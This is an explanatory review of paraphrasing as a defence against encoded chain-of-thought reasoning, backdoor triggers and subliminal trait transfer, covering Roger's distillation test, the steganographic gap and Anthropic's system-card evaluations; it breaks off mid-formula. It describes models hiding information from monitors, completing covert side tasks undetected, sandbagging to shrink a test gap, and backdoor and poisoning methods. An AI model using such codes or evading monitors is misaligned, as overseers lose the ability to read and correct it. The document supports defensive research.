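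### Exposing a signal instead of deleting it

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* does train a paraphraser. The aim was to make hidden content readable.

The task was to track whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. The researchers trained a model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They compared it with an outsider, a model trained on the same task without the codewords. Both had to answer immediately after reading coded reasoning. The reasoning raised the first model's accuracy by 52 percentage points but the outsider's by only about four. The steganographic gap measures this difference.

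A paraphraser can close the gap in two ways. It can replace the codeword "Sun" with "heads", so that the reasoning helps the outsider as much as the model that wrote it, or it can delete the codewords, so that the reasoning helps neither. An overseer can understand the model's reasoning only in the first case.

Anwar and colleagues wanted the paraphraser to expose the signal. They rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for narrowing the gap and penalized it whenever a rewrite changed the coded model's answer. If the paraphraser deleted the codewords, the coded model would have to guess how the coin had landed and would often change its answer, which would trigger the penalty.

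The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap. It made the reasoning much more helpful to the outsider and preserved its value to the coded model. Another paraphraser, trained to support correct answers and leave the coded model's answer unchanged, did not achieve this. The first one evidently learned to translate because it was rewarded for narrowing the gap.

The model can still use a signal that has been exposed, so someone has to read the translated reasoning and act on it. Deleting the signal stops the model from using it but leaves overseers unaware that it was there. Which is better depends on whether they want to study the model or just need it to work safely.

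The penalty encourages the model to reveal hidden content only if its answer depends on that content. If the same model had also hidden a note about how to avoid an inspection, deleting the note would not change its answer about the coin, so the penalty would not discourage hiding it. The code was also very simple, and the researchers knew what task it was meant for. A defender looking for an unknown code would have to guess what the model might be using it for.

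### What it costs a model that hides nothing

Rewriting can hurt a model's performance even if its reasoning contains no hidden code. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, rewrote a model's reasoning paragraph by paragraph, which seemed to distract the model. Just asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no rewriting, lowered its accuracy on math problems by 7%.

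Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured a similar effect in nine reasoning models. They took 600 competition math problems that all nine had solved and stopped each chain of thought at one of five points. A paraphraser rewrote everything up to that point, and the model continued from the rewrite eight times. They mainly counted how often at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

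The models still usually solved these problems, but paraphrasing reduced their accuracy more consistently than the other six changes in the study, which included inserting a false mathematical fact. On science and logic problems, inserting noise did more damage than paraphrasing.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the loss to the paraphrases expressing less doubt. Reasoning models often write remarks such as "wait" or "let me check", which can lead them to find and correct a mistake. About 15% of sentences in the original reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrases. The models then adopted the more confident style, and only 8% of the sentences they wrote next expressed doubt. Seven of the nine models also shortened their reasoning, by 22% to 62%.

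The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand and concluded that the content was intact. Expressions of doubt add no facts about the problem, so a check for missing facts will not reveal that one was removed, but they still affect what the model does next. In the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an early rewrite raised the success rate by three percentage points, while adding it after a late rewrite made almost no difference.

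The added price and delay depend on how often the paraphraser runs. Roger and Greenblatt calculated that having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's answers would add 5% to the price at October 2023 rates. It would add 50% to the wait, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

Rewriting all of the reasoning after every step would take much more computation than rewriting only the newest passage. Over 100 passages of equal length, the paraphraser would have to process 5,050 passages instead of 100. The reasoning model normally saves its calculations for text it has already read, and it would have to redo them whenever that text changed. Sheffield and colleagues expect developers to reserve the method for important security uses or for models that monitor other models.

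### Training with a paraphraser

Developers could train the model to work with a paraphraser, so that rewritten text no longer distracts it. This could also help keep its reasoning readable. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* explains that if the model's language drifts into a form the paraphraser cannot interpret, the rewrites will lose content and the model will do worse. Training would then push the model back toward language the paraphraser can interpret.

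A model trained with a paraphraser could learn a code that survives the paraphrasing. Adding the paraphraser only at deployment avoids this, but, as Roger found, rewritten text may distract a model that has never worked with it. *A Concrete Roadmap* also suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first will fail against the second.

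Models may also adapt to paraphrasing without further training. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of agents could learn over repeated exchanges to communicate secretly through a fixed paraphraser. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that signals carried by reasoning habits, such as when a model checks its work, often survive ordinary rewriting, although a paraphraser told which habit to flatten can weaken them considerably.

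## Training on paraphrased reasoning to test for hidden content

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it solves a problem can disrupt its work, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the reasoning contained a code. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on paraphrased reasoning and then testing it without paraphrasing. If it does as well as a model trained on the original reasoning, the exact original wording probably did not matter much.

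### How the test works

The test checks whether a model learned codes during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards it for correct answers. It starts from the base model, which has been pre-trained but has not gone through reinforcement learning.

1. Researchers collect reasoning that led the fully trained model to correct answers.
2. A paraphraser rewrites it.
3. The researchers train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. Training one model on another's text in this way is known as distillation.
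4. Both copies solve new problems and write their own reasoning, with no paraphraser involved.
5. The researchers compare the two copies' accuracy.

Suppose the trained model uses a numbered list to record that a quantity is negative and a bulleted list to record that it is positive. A copy trained on the original reasoning could learn this code. If the paraphraser turns every list into bullets, a copy trained on the paraphrases can't learn the code and should make more mistakes, provided the code was useful. Both copies have to start from the base model because a copy of the fully trained model might already have learned the code.

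### Roger's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Roger ran this test in 2025 on an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a version saved partway through training). Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led the checkpoint to correct answers on math problems. On 1,500 samples from MATH, a set of competition problems, a copy trained on the paraphrases was almost as accurate as a copy trained on the originals. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning did not play a significant role in the checkpoint's performance on MATH.

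A paraphraser that always made the same substitutions could have preserved a code. For example, if it turned every numbered list into bullets and every bulleted list into numbers, a code based on list style would still work with its symbols swapped. Roger therefore gave the paraphraser rules for standardizing the style and let it choose its words with some randomness. The rules also kept the text in ordinary English and common mathematical notation, since the base model might find an unusual style harder to learn. Roughly 10% of the paraphrases were more than 25% longer or shorter than the originals, and Roger dropped these along with their originals.

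Roger's published examples show that the rewriting was uneven. In one problem, the model has three corners of a rectangle and subtracts them in pairs. The paraphrase keeps the three subtractions in the same order, so it would have preserved any message encoded in that order.

In another example, the model was asked for the cosecant of 330 degrees. It reached the correct answer, −2, and decided to double-check it. The paraphraser changed this into a statement that the answer was wrong, followed by the check. The copy trained on paraphrases learned to say "This is wrong" about correct steps. On the same problem, it calculated the cosine of 330 degrees correctly and then rejected the result. Paraphrasing thus distorted some of the reasoning, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

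### Variations and controls

Roger also tried cutting the reasoning into chunks and paraphrasing each chunk separately, with slightly different instructions. The copy trained on these paraphrases was slightly less accurate, and the paraphrases were less consistent in style. Roger had not removed paraphrases whose length had changed a lot, and notes that the true shortfall in accuracy is therefore slightly larger than the scores show.

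Four weaker base models, labeled XL, L, M and S, did much worse than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model after the same training. For them too, it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases.

With model L, Roger also deleted words at random from the training text. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. If the originals had contained a fragile code, deletions should have lowered accuracy more for the originals than for the paraphrases, but Roger found no significant difference. Roger considers this evidence ambiguous, partly because base models struggle to imitate badly damaged text whether or not it contains a code.

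Two controls tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Roger trained one copy of the model to answer with no reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Counting gives a model more tokens to compute with but no useful text to build on. Both copies did poorly, so the reasoning was useful on these problems. This makes the result more informative than most of Lanham and colleagues' earlier comparisons, where reasoning barely improved accuracy.

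### How much could a hidden code have contributed?

When readers asked how much hidden reasoning the test might have missed, Roger gave a rough upper limit. Let h be the number of percentage points that a code adds to accuracy, s the share of that benefit that the paraphraser destroys, and d the difference in accuracy between the two copies. If nothing else affects the scores, then

h = d / s

Roger read the paraphrases and thought it very unlikely that they had broken less than a fifth of any wording code, so h should be at most five times d. The difference was about 1.4 points, so the limit on h was about 7 points. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy by more than 50 points, so a code could explain only a small part of the benefit. Roger would have been very concerned by a difference of 5 points, because the limit would then have been 25 points, about half the benefit.

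The limit is uncertain because each accuracy score has a standard error of about one point. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true difference could be about 4 points, which would raise the limit to about 20. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller because both copies answered the same questions.

Roger also points out that a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the gain in accuracy, and a model could then do a lot of hidden reasoning that adds little to its score. For safety, the main concern is whether a model can think without revealing what it is thinking about, and math scores measure that only indirectly.

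### Use in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes reports called system cards on the abilities and safety of its new models. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a repeat of Roger's test, and the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes another.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Pieces of reasoning | Paraphraser | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
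| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early checkpoint | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.6, checkpoint before the final version | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025, a math competition |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's internal math benchmark |

In both newer tests, the copies made 16 attempts at each problem. All the training examples were math problems that the model had solved without tools such as a calculator or code. New instructions made the paraphraser repeat long stretches of the original less often than Roger's paraphraser did.

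Anthropic describes the two copies' scores as very similar for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It concludes that most of the information the models use from their reasoning on math tasks is likely understandable to humans. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a paraphraser might preserve a pattern that a human reader would miss. The scores show only that whatever the paraphraser removed was not important for accuracy.

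The tests took a lot of resources to run, so they used checkpoints. Anthropic expects the final version of Mythos Preview to give similar results, since a code would probably develop gradually and the checkpoint had already gone through most of its reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also tries to keep the reward from depending on what a model writes in its reasoning, because that dependence could teach the model to hide things. During Opus 4.6's training, a technical error let the content of the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Most of these came late in training, and all involved simulated users who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse. A test on math problems might not reveal a habit that the model learned in those episodes.

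A model can also leave a thought out of its reasoning altogether, so there is no hidden content for paraphrasing to disrupt. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 4% to 5% of attempts, and its advantage over other models came from keeping its written reasoning on the ordinary work. Anthropic therefore cautions that Mythos Preview may not always write down the information a monitor needs, even if it doesn't encode anything in its reasoning.

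Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning, but none on the paraphrasing test. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at this kind of control and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

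### Why either result is ambiguous

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* notes that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. It also argues that either result of the paraphrasing test would be ambiguous.

| Result | Explanations without a useful code | Explanations with a useful code |
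|---|---|---|
| The two copies score about the same | The paraphrases kept everything that mattered | The paraphraser left the code in, or neither copy learned to use it |
| The copy trained on paraphrases scores lower | The paraphraser damaged the reasoning or made it harder to learn from | The paraphraser removed the code |

The two copies may perform equally well because neither learned the code. A model might develop a code over a long period of reinforcement learning, while the base model sees only about 10,000 examples of it, which may be too few for the copy trained on originals to learn it. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing that copy with the model that wrote the reasoning. If the copy is much less accurate, it may have failed to learn something important.

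Anwar and colleagues support their objection with their experiment on loan summaries. A mild rewrite left most of the planted signals readable, and a more aggressive one damaged the facts. They adapted the mild instructions from Roger's, so the results are most relevant to Roger's original test. The results may apply less well to the tests in the system cards, which used a paraphraser that copied less of the original text.

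The loan experiment also covered only part of the procedure. Anwar and colleagues showed paraphrased summaries to models that already knew each code, but did not train new models on the paraphrases, as the full test requires. They infer that a new model would learn any code the paraphraser left in. This is plausible for a code that survives paraphrasing nearly every time, but less certain for one that the paraphraser removes from half of the examples.

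Roger had acknowledged several of these problems, including incomplete or reversible rewriting and a style that is harder to learn. Roger also noted that a code might help only during reinforcement learning. A model might use hidden reasoning to discover good solution methods and then write them out openly. Both copies could learn the methods from the text, so they would score the same even though the original model had used a code.

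The result may also depend on the paraphraser. A reader suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might know the same code as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and preserve it. Roger thought this very unlikely but was curious what results other paraphrasers would give. The paraphraser also has to be capable enough, and Roger had given up on Claude 3.5 Haiku because it was so hard to get it to paraphrase long texts. The reasoning in the experiment came from a model that could reason at length. Roger did not test a model that has to keep its reasoning short, which would have more to gain from a compact code.

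### What the test still supports

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the procedure is a poor test for encoded reasoning. But a result with two possible explanations can still be informative if it is more likely under one than the other.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a wording code. Assume that the two copies score the same 90% of the time if there is no code, and 40% of the time if there is one, because the paraphraser sometimes fails. If they do score the same, the probability of a code falls to

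(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10

The result halved the tester's estimate. If the code were in the meaning of the text, a faithful paraphraser would preserve it, and equal scores would be about as likely with the code as without it. The estimate would then stay at 20%.

These probabilities are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the real tests. The real tests are decent evidence that fragile patterns in wording or formatting contributed little to the Claude models' accuracy on math problems. They provide little evidence about codes in the meaning, or about tasks other than math. Roger was more worried about codes in the meaning for the same reason, but guessed that models of the time used them as little as codes in the wording. The upper limit of 7 points doesn't apply to codes in the meaning, because it assumes that the paraphraser destroys at least a fifth of the code's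 benefit.

If the copy trained on paraphrases scores clearly lower, the result is best treated as a reason to investigate. Researchers could check the paraphrases for missing steps and false statements, such as those in the cosecant example, then correct them and train again. If the copy still scores lower, a hidden code becomes a more likely explanation.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that does not need a paraphraser. It compares how much the same text helps two models, one that may know the code and an outsider that does not. The steganographic gap is

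gap = (A₁ with the text − A₁ without it) − (A₂ with the text − A₂ without it)

where A₁ is the accuracy of the model that may know the code and A₂ is the accuracy of the outsider. Accuracy can be replaced by any other measure of success. Both models receive the same instructions and have to answer at once, without writing any reasoning of their own.

For example, suppose the model under test answers 50% of questions correctly without the reasoning text and 90% with it, while the outsider goes from 45% to 60%. The text raises the model's accuracy by 40 points and the outsider's by 15, so the gap is 25 points. Subtracting 60 from 90 would give 30, but 5 of those points come from the model's higher accuracy without the text.

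The normalized gap is the gap divided by the model's own gain. In this example it is 25/40, or about 0.63, so the outsider misses about 63% of the benefit that the model gets from the text. In the experiment with codewords for coin flips, the normalized gap was 0.92.

The gap also grows gradually with the amount of hidden content. Anwar and colleagues gave one model plain reasoning and gave an outsider the same reasoning with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the outsider was another copy of the same model, the normalized gap rose from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were.

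The accuracy gap exposed all six signals in the loan experiment, including the two that were carried by meaning and survived both paraphrasers. The outsider was the copy trained to judge ordinary summaries with no hidden signal. The models that knew the codes made the correct decision every time, which put them 27 to 52 points ahead of the outsider. For this test, the researchers subtracted the outsider's accuracy from theirs without measuring how any of the models did with no summary. This gives the same result as the full formula if the outsider and the models that knew the codes would have done equally well without a summary.

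Researchers can also use the gap to check a paraphraser, by measuring it before and after the rewrite. If a large gap remains, the code has probably survived. For the two meaning signals, the gap was still 42 and 30 points after the aggressive rewrite. Damage to the facts is less of a problem here than in a simple accuracy test, because it affects the outsider as well.

### Choosing the outsider and the task

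A gap shows that the outsider could not use some of the information in the text, but it does not show that anyone hid that information. An outsider that is bad at the task may also miss information that is stated plainly. It may also benefit more from plain text than a stronger model would, because it has more to learn. In the Rot13 experiment, a smaller outsider produced a negative gap when few words were in cipher.

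In the loan experiment, part of the gap came from the outsider's unfamiliarity with the style of the summaries rather than from hidden information. For one of the formatting signals, the summaries were longer and more analytical than the ones the outsider had learned from, and the outsider accepted applications regardless of the finances. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35.

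An outsider that resembles the model under test can cause the opposite mistake, making the test miss hidden content. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher about a secret input that would trigger a flaw in a program. They then compared how well the trained model and an outsider could recover the secret from that reasoning. The gap was smaller when the outsider was an ordinary GPT-4.1 than when it was GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a model from the same family may partly understand the cipher, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards limited its performance.

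The outsider's knowledge of the code also matters, but the effect isn't simple. In the coin task results shown in the table, one model knew four codewords ("Sun", "East", "Moon" and "West"), another knew only "Sun" and "Moon", and a third knew none.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Outsider | Codewords the outsider did not know | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows four codewords | Knows none | 4 | 0.92 |
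| Knows four codewords | Knows two | 2 | 0.29 |
| Knows two codewords | Knows none | 2 | 0.70 |

The outsider lacked the same number of codewords in the last two rows, but the gaps were very different. An outsider that already knows part of a code may guess the rest from context. When the researchers made outsiders reason for longer before answering, the outsiders worked out the meanings of "Sun" and "Moon" more often, and the gap shrank. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several outsiders of different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable outsiders is better evidence of a code.

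The tester also has to choose a task that depends on the hidden information. Rot13 leaves numbers unchanged, so an outsider could still use the enciphered reasoning to answer math questions, and the gap was close to zero. The researchers had also added to some of the texts remarks suggesting that the model knew it was being tested. The same cipher produced a large gap when the task was to detect those remarks.

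In the loan experiment, the researchers knew that the code concerned the loan decision, so they could test for that directly. With a real model, they would have to guess what it might be hiding. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a range of tasks based on specific threats, but each task needs known correct answers. They also concede that the test can miss information that a model won't act on until later.

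A gap of zero does not mean a text is harmless, either. In another version of the loan task, the researchers trained a model to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. The outsider could read the tone as well as the model, and both made about 88% of decisions correctly. The gap was not positive because nothing was hidden from the outsider, but the summaries still passed on a bias based on nationality.

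A model that knows about the test could also shrink the gap by deliberately doing badly. It would have to estimate how well the outsider will do, since ignoring the text completely would look suspicious. Testers can make that estimate harder by using several outsiders and keeping their identities secret.

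## Rewriting training data to remove triggers and hidden traits

A developer can also paraphrase a model's training data to try to remove triggers or hidden traits. The rewriting happens once, before training, so it adds no delay when people use the model.

In a backdoor attack, a trigger planted in the training data later sets off an unwanted behavior. To prevent this, a paraphraser has to remove the trigger from the examples or change the behavior they teach. It also has to succeed almost every time. Halloran and Bhatt mention an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of negative answers from zero to 40%. If an attacker poisoned 5% of a data set and the paraphraser missed one poisoned example in 50, 0.1% of the data would still be poisoned.

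Subliminal learning does not require a trigger. A model with a certain trait writes slightly differently from a model without it, even on unrelated subjects. A paraphraser would have to remove these small differences throughout the data set without adding a trait of its own.

### Odd words and biblical style

*Text Laundering*, by Jiang, Shi and colleagues, compared how well paraphrasing removes two kinds of trigger. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to sort texts into categories such as sports news and business news. The training data contained a backdoor, so the models usually put texts with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category. ChatGPT paraphrased each new text before the models classified it. The researchers did not rewrite the training data, so the study measures how often a rewrite disables a trigger but not what a model learns from rewritten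 examples.

As a trigger, the attacker either inserted a meaningless token at a random place in the text or rewrote the whole text in the style of the Bible. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Trigger | Texts | Attack success, original | Attack success, paraphrased | Accuracy on clean texts, original | Accuracy on clean texts, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd token | News | 100% | 2.7% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
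| Odd token | Short phrases with a positive or negative tone | 100% | 11.8% | 94.7% | 91.8% |
| Odd token | Movie reviews | 100% | 17.1% | 83.4% | 85.9% |
| Biblical style | News | 89.7% | 37.1% | 91.3% | 87.4% |
| Biblical style | Short phrases with a positive or negative tone | 86.7% | 50.3% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Biblical style | Tweets, some of them hateful | 90.1% | 36.3% | 93.1% | 86.1% |

Paraphrasing cut the odd token's average success rate across both classifiers from 100% to 12%, and the biblical style's from 90% to 43%. A paraphrase can drop a meaningless token without changing what the text means, but it may preserve some of the text's style. The style trigger was hardest to remove from short phrases, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of changing the style of a sentence fragment.

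Paraphrasing still worked much better against the style trigger than ONION, an older defense that deletes words that make a text look improbable. ONION cut the odd token's success rate to 42% on average but left the style trigger's at 87%, because a style does not depend on any single word.

Accuracy on clean texts fell by an average of about one percentage point for classifiers with the odd-token backdoor and five points for those with the style backdoor. ChatGPT tends to make texts more formal, and Jiang and colleagues warn that this can make the rewritten texts less like the classifier's training texts.

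They also trained a small model, GPT-2, to imitate ChatGPT's paraphrases, so that a defender could run it locally. It was almost as good at removing the odd token, leaving an average attack success rate of 15%, but much worse at removing the style (62%). It also reduced accuracy more, by about seven and nine points.

A topic can be a trigger too. Halloran and Bhatt describe a backdoor that makes a model respond negatively to queries that begin with "OpenAI". Like the year 2024 in the earlier example, the name is part of the query's meaning, so a faithful paraphrase is likely to keep it.

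### Rewriting examples before training

Halloran and Bhatt tested rewriting the training data itself. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on data with five kinds of backdoor. Each backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when its trigger was present.

Their own method gives the rewriter harmless text to imitate:

1. A search program finds the harmless examples most similar to the training example.
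2. The rewriter receives these examples, the training example and instructions to make it safe.
3. The rewriter's output replaces the training example.

They also tested data poisoning without a trigger, using 5,000 training examples, of which 2% were harmful. Harmful examples of this kind weaken a model's refusals whatever the prompt says. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Treatment of the training data | Harmful answers when the trigger was present | Harmful answers after poisoning without a trigger |
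|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewrite with an earlier security prompt | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Rewrite with their safety prompt | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Rewrite with their safety prompt and harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing almost halved the backdoors' success but did little against poisoning without a trigger. On the two Llama models, it did not help at all. This is expected, because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful answer still teaches the model to give harmful answers.

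The same problem may explain why some backdoor attacks still succeeded after paraphrasing. If the paraphraser removes the trigger from an example but keeps the harmful request and the compliant answer, the example no longer teaches the model to respond to the trigger, but it still teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, whether or not the trigger is present.

The harmless examples helped most against poisoning without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt prove that, under their assumptions, such examples always make a safe rewrite more likely, though the theorem does not establish by how much. In practice, the protection was incomplete. Before any poisoning, the four models complied with only 13% of the harmful requests.

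To see whether rewriting damages useful data, Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote a clean instruction data set and trained the same models on it. On seven standard tests, plain paraphrasing raised three models' average scores by 1% to 4% and lowered the fourth's by 0.2%. In one timed experiment, plain paraphrasing increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.4 minutes, and adding harmless examples brought it to 6.5. The best defense without rewriting, which filters the trained model's output during generation, took 34 minutes and still allowed 49% of backdoor attacks on average.

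### Traits in unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their best-known experiment, a model that preferred owls (the teacher) wrote lists of numbers, and a model trained on those lists (the student) came to name owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behavior also spread this way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

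A paraphraser can do little with a list of numbers, because changing the numbers changes the content. Paraphrasing makes more sense for ordinary prose, which can express the same content in many ways.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced the trait to a small number of "divergence tokens", as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. These are the points where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher, for example, might differ at only a few points in a text. Rewording the text at those points could remove much of the signal, but a paraphraser would not have their locations.

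According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues also found that rewording weakened transmission. However, Schrodi's group reworded the task prompt, so the student saw a different version from the teacher.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried the same approach on five models of up to 8 billion parameters. A teacher model with an animal preference wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers then replaced the instructions that followed each problem, using 5,184 phrasings from GPT-5, but left the teacher's reasoning unchanged. In many cases, the student still picked up the preference. Because the student was still learning from the teacher's own words, this result is weak evidence of how well paraphrasing the reasoning would work as a defense.

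### A paraphraser that passes on its own preference

In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with instructions to imbue its answers with its love for a particular animal. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and the teacher paraphrased each one 15 or 16 times. As a control, the same model also paraphrased the sentences without those instructions.

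The researchers kept only paraphrases with a high fidelity score and removed any that contained words related to the animal, comments about the task or a refusal. For dolphins and eagles, a second judge model rechecked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%.

They then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each and asked each copy 50 questions about its favorite animal, repeating each question 200 times. The table shows how much more often students of the animal-loving teacher named the animal than students of the control teacher did.

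| Animal | Original sentences | Increase in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated to animals | 19.1 | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | Unrelated to animals | 11.1 | below 0.001 |
| Owl | Unrelated to animals | 3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | Unrelated to animals | 2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | Unrelated to animals | 2.1 | 0.026 |
| Dolphin | Hostile to dolphins | 18.1 | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | Hostile to eagles | 12.8 | below 0.001 |

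The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles and small for elephants and wolves. The increase for owls was larger than for elephants or wolves, but it varied more from question to question and could be due to chance.

In the last two rows, the teacher paraphrased sentences that criticized its favorite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The preference spread about as strongly as before. The control teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so the frequent mentions of the animal do not explain the result. The teacher also rarely softened the criticism. Among the paraphrases that the second judge flagged, Gisler and colleagues found seven about dolphins and two about eagles that softened or reversed it, at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

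They also looked for words that the animal-loving teachers used unusually often. For instance, "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the control's, but each use made sense in its sentence, so a developer reading the data would have had little reason to suspect that the teacher loved dolphins.

Gisler and colleagues used only one model as both teacher and student. No human checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so small differences may remain. The instruction to imbue every answer with love for the animal may also produce a stronger signal than a paraphraser's unprompted bias would.

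### A single direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues traced subliminal learning mainly to a single direction in the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. Let h(s, x) be the activations when the model reads the prompt x after the instructions s. The effect of telling a teacher to love cats is then the average difference

v = average over x of [h("love cats", x) − h(neutral, x)]

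This gives a vector (a list of numbers) that can be added to the model's activations or removed from them. Adding it to a model with neutral instructions makes the model behave somewhat as if someone had told it to love cats.

Blank and colleagues found that training on the teacher's number lists shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher as it wrote the lists, the lists passed on little of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. The direction also played this role when the training data was code or paraphrases.

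This account may explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. Across 16 animals, training tended to pass on the preference when adding the vector directly to an untrained model also produced it. For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, adding the vector had no effect and training did not pass on the preference. Something similar could explain the uneven results for dolphins and wolves, though Blank and colleagues studied different models.

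It also suggests why subliminal learning rarely works between unrelated models. Adding a vector changes a model's writing in ways that reflect the vector's meaning, such as more mentions of cats, and in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the peculiarities, and a student with the same internal structure can learn the vector from them. A different model represents cats differently, so the same peculiarities do not push it toward cats.

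The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. Blank and colleagues saw it when they trained only a small set of added parameters, which is a common way to save computation, but not when they trained all of the student's parameters.

### Which model does the rewriting

The choice of paraphraser therefore matters. A paraphraser that has the unwanted trait and shares the student's base model can add the trait to the data. An unrelated model should replace many of the teacher's peculiar word choices with its own, and the student is less likely to learn a trait from those.

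A clean copy of the student's own base model might also work, because its word choices should mostly reflect tendencies the student already has. However, it may be more likely than an unrelated model to reproduce the teacher's phrasing, and developers would need to be sure that the copy was clean.

Banning suspicious words while an affected model writes is less promising. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told models to love certain animals or feel certain emotions, then had them write lists of numbers, symbols or code. They repeatedly banned the character whose frequency the trait had raised most. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, another character then became unusually frequent. When they banned all digits, a model told to love snails and asked for numbers wrote "Snail" instead, and when they banned that word, it wrote fragments such as "snai".

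The bans still reduced what students learned. In one comparison of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher, the widest ban left the difference in their character frequencies at 81% of its original size but cut the transfer of the preference to about a quarter of its original level. A visible trace in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much of a trait a student will learn. When Kim and Choi instead altered the small part of the teacher's circuitry that wrote the trait into its output, the transfer fell by half.

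An independent paraphraser has an advantage over these bans because the affected model has already finished writing and cannot shift the signal to other words. But there are few direct tests of whether such a paraphraser removes a trait. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that having a different model paraphrase every answer usually weakened a planted preference but seldom removed it.

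That result may not apply to the traits Cloud and colleagues studied, because the planted preference also spread between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post by the same group, acknowledges that its filtered texts still had faint associations with the subject the teacher had been told to favor. A faithful paraphrase would tend to keep such associations, since they are part of the meaning. In the comments, one reader proposed calling this kind of transfer "subtle generalization" and reserving "subliminal learning" for traits that do not spread between different models.

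A more direct test would start with prose from a teacher that has a trait only related models can pick up. Researchers would train one student on the original prose, another on paraphrases by an unrelated model, and a third on paraphrases by a copy of the teacher without the trait. None of these studies made that comparison, so the main support for using an independent paraphraser is the evidence that subliminal learning is model-specific.

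### Limiting what the student learns

Developers can also leave the data alone and change the training. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalize the student for moving too far from its original predictions early in training. At time t, the student minimizes

L(t) = L_data + λ(t) · D

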